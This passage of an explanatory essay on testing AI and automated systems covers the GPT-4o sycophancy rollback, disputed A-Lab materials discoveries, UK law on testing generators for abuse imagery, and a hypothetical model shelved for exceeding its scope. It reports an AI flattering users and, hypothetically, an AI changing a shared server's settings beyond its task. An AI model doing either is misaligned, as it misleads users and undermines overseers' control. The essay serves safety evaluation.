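OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million, so even a fault that lasts a few days can affect a very large number of people.

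Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early. A sycophancy test mainly guards against a repeat of the same failure. Hands-on testing and early trials could also reveal problems that nobody has listed. So could the later audits of simulated conversations, which would have detected calculator hacking. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations will not catch everything.

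### An automated laboratory with an automated check

People could recognise the fault in GPT-4o once they used the model, but even experts may disagree about whether an output is valid when it is a new material. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an automated laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Researchers give it a list of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggest ingredients and temperatures, robots mix and heat the powders, and software identifies the products from X-ray measurements.

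*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The A-Lab's software had no earlier experimental reports on the targets, so it compared its X-ray measurements with simulated ones. But other chemists had already published reports on the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

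When X-rays hit a crystalline powder, they scatter in a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The A-Lab identified each product as follows:

1. For each target, the software simulated 200 X-ray patterns of the predicted compound and 200 of each known compound with related elements. It varied the patterns to imitate impurities and other flaws, and trained a neural network on them.
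2. The network examined the real pattern 100 times, each time with a random half of the connections in some of its layers switched off. The most frequent answer became the identification, and its share of the 100 answers became the confidence.
3. A second program adjusted a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement.
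4. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab moved on. Otherwise, it tried another recipe, if it had one.

The main difficulty was disorder, in which two elements such as magnesium and nickel share the same crystal positions at random instead of each having its own. The researchers chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database that contains only ordered structures. A compound that chemists already know in its disordered form can therefore appear there as a new, ordered compound. The X-ray patterns of the two forms can be almost identical.

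Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
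|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, when a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| A fit too poor to identify the compound or its purity | 18 |
| A different crystal structure in the analysis from the one predicted | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that was already known | 3 |

Five of the compounds contained lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in several variants, including one with tin. The predicted and known structures of the A-Lab's tin compound have almost the same X-ray pattern, so even a perfect analysis of the X-ray data could not have shown that the compound was new.

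In other cases, the data did contain evidence against the predicted order. For an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, one diffraction peak should be 59% as strong as the strongest peak if the crystal is ordered, but only 33% if it is disordered. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated that peak.

Leeman and colleagues argue that the researchers should have tested whether known compounds could explain each pattern, instead of only looking for evidence of the new compound. The same applies to any validity oracle, because an output consistent with a claim may be equally consistent with a less interesting explanation.

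Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he supplied additional data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim is reasonable for an experiment in automation, but it does not make the automated analysis good enough to establish a discovery.

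Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) states that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The researchers removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They then analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, and the corrected paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.

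The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, therefore reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. In each successful case, the researchers could fit the X-ray pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This answers part of the criticism about poor fits. However, they count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, and Leeman and colleagues had argued that many of the products were disordered in this way. Both sides could therefore be right about many of the compounds, because the A-Lab can make its target without discovering a new material.

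The predictions and the automated analysis both used ordered structures from the Materials Project for the targets, so the analysis was poorly suited to detecting that a target was really a known disordered compound. An oracle that relies on the same data as the generator may miss the generator's characteristic mistakes.

An unreliable oracle is a bigger problem when a system makes repeated attempts. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target. If its software wrongly reported success for 5% of failed recipes, and these errors were independent, a target that none of six recipes could make would have about a 26% chance of at least one false success. The laboratory would then stop working on that target, so later experiments would not correct the mistake.

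The team re-examined 40 compounds, and the results for four of them (10%) were inconclusive. Even if these 40 were a random sample of what such a laboratory would report, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. This is also only the share of compounds for which X-ray data were inconclusive, not the share the A-Lab got wrong.

### Testing for output that is illegal to produce

Testing some safeguards can break the law. In the United Kingdom, making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material is illegal even if the images are AI-generated. If a developer tested whether a generator could produce such material and the safeguards failed, the test would create illegal images.

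A generator can produce such material even if its training data contains none, because it can combine concepts that never appeared together in training. Child-safety guidance therefore advises developers to keep certain kinds of training data separate. This precaution is sensible, but developers can't measure how well it works without a test. With no tests, *n* is zero in the 3/*n* formula, so the formula gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

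The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes software that compares files with a police database of known images. The software recognises only images already in the database, so it would usually miss a generator's output, which tends to be new.

The factsheet also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material online, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. These figures show that the harm is real and suggest that it is growing quickly. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any generator, because nobody knows the total number of outputs. Offenders also adapt models for this purpose, so many cases may be weak evidence about the version that the developer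 released.

In November 2025, the government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers who check whether AI models can produce child abuse images. Hanson (2025) introduced the necessary amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Later that month, the government told the House of Lords that AI developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they ran such tests (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The proposed defence also covered tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said in a press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers.

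The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, 2026, but testing did not immediately become legal for every developer. The factsheet describes the testing defence as a delegated power, so ministers must still use it to permit particular organisations to test. In July, the law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* that the Act was not fully in force and some parts depended on further regulations.

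The Act also creates an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for this abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. In late August, the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked that offence as "prospective" for England and Wales, meaning it was not yet in force. Testing is no safer for developers in the meantime, because the older laws against making and possessing the images still apply. A developer should therefore not begin such tests until regulations in force clearly cover both the organisation and its planned tests.

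Authorised testing would let developers find failures, check whether their repairs work and estimate an upper limit for the failure rate. That limit would not apply to versions that offenders adapt after release. Governments may face the same problem with other requirements where producing the invalid output is itself dangerous or illegal. They can authorise a few testers under strict controls or accept that nobody will have direct evidence of whether the safeguards work.

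### GPT-6.1 Astra: a problem found before release

Tests before release can also find a serious problem in time to stop a release. In a hypothetical case, a developer shelves a new model because internal tests show that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. For example, when a user asks it to correct one file, it might also change the settings of a shared server.

Finding a failure takes far less testing than ruling one out. If a model exceeds its scope in one task out of 50, a test of 200 independent tasks has a 98% chance of revealing the problem. The developer can then conclude that the model is not ready without knowing the exact failure rate or covering every possible task. However, the test has to measure the relevant behaviour, and OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not.

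Shelving the model keeps a known fault away from the public, but it also prevents anyone from comparing the test results with the model's behavior in public use. The model might have caused serious damage, or the tests might have been much harder than ordinary tasks. The decision could be right in either case, since the loss from waiting may be small compared with the possible harm. The developer could make the case more informative by publishing the number of test tasks, the share in which the model exceeded its scope, and how closely the tasks resembled real use.

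Successful checks before release are probably under-represented in case reports, because users complain about a faulty release, but a cancelled one may be known only inside the company. We therefore can't use counts of published cases to estimate how often these checks succeed.

If the developer changes the model and tries again, it needs a new random sample of tasks, as with any patched generator. The sample needs to contain far more tasks than it took to find the fault.
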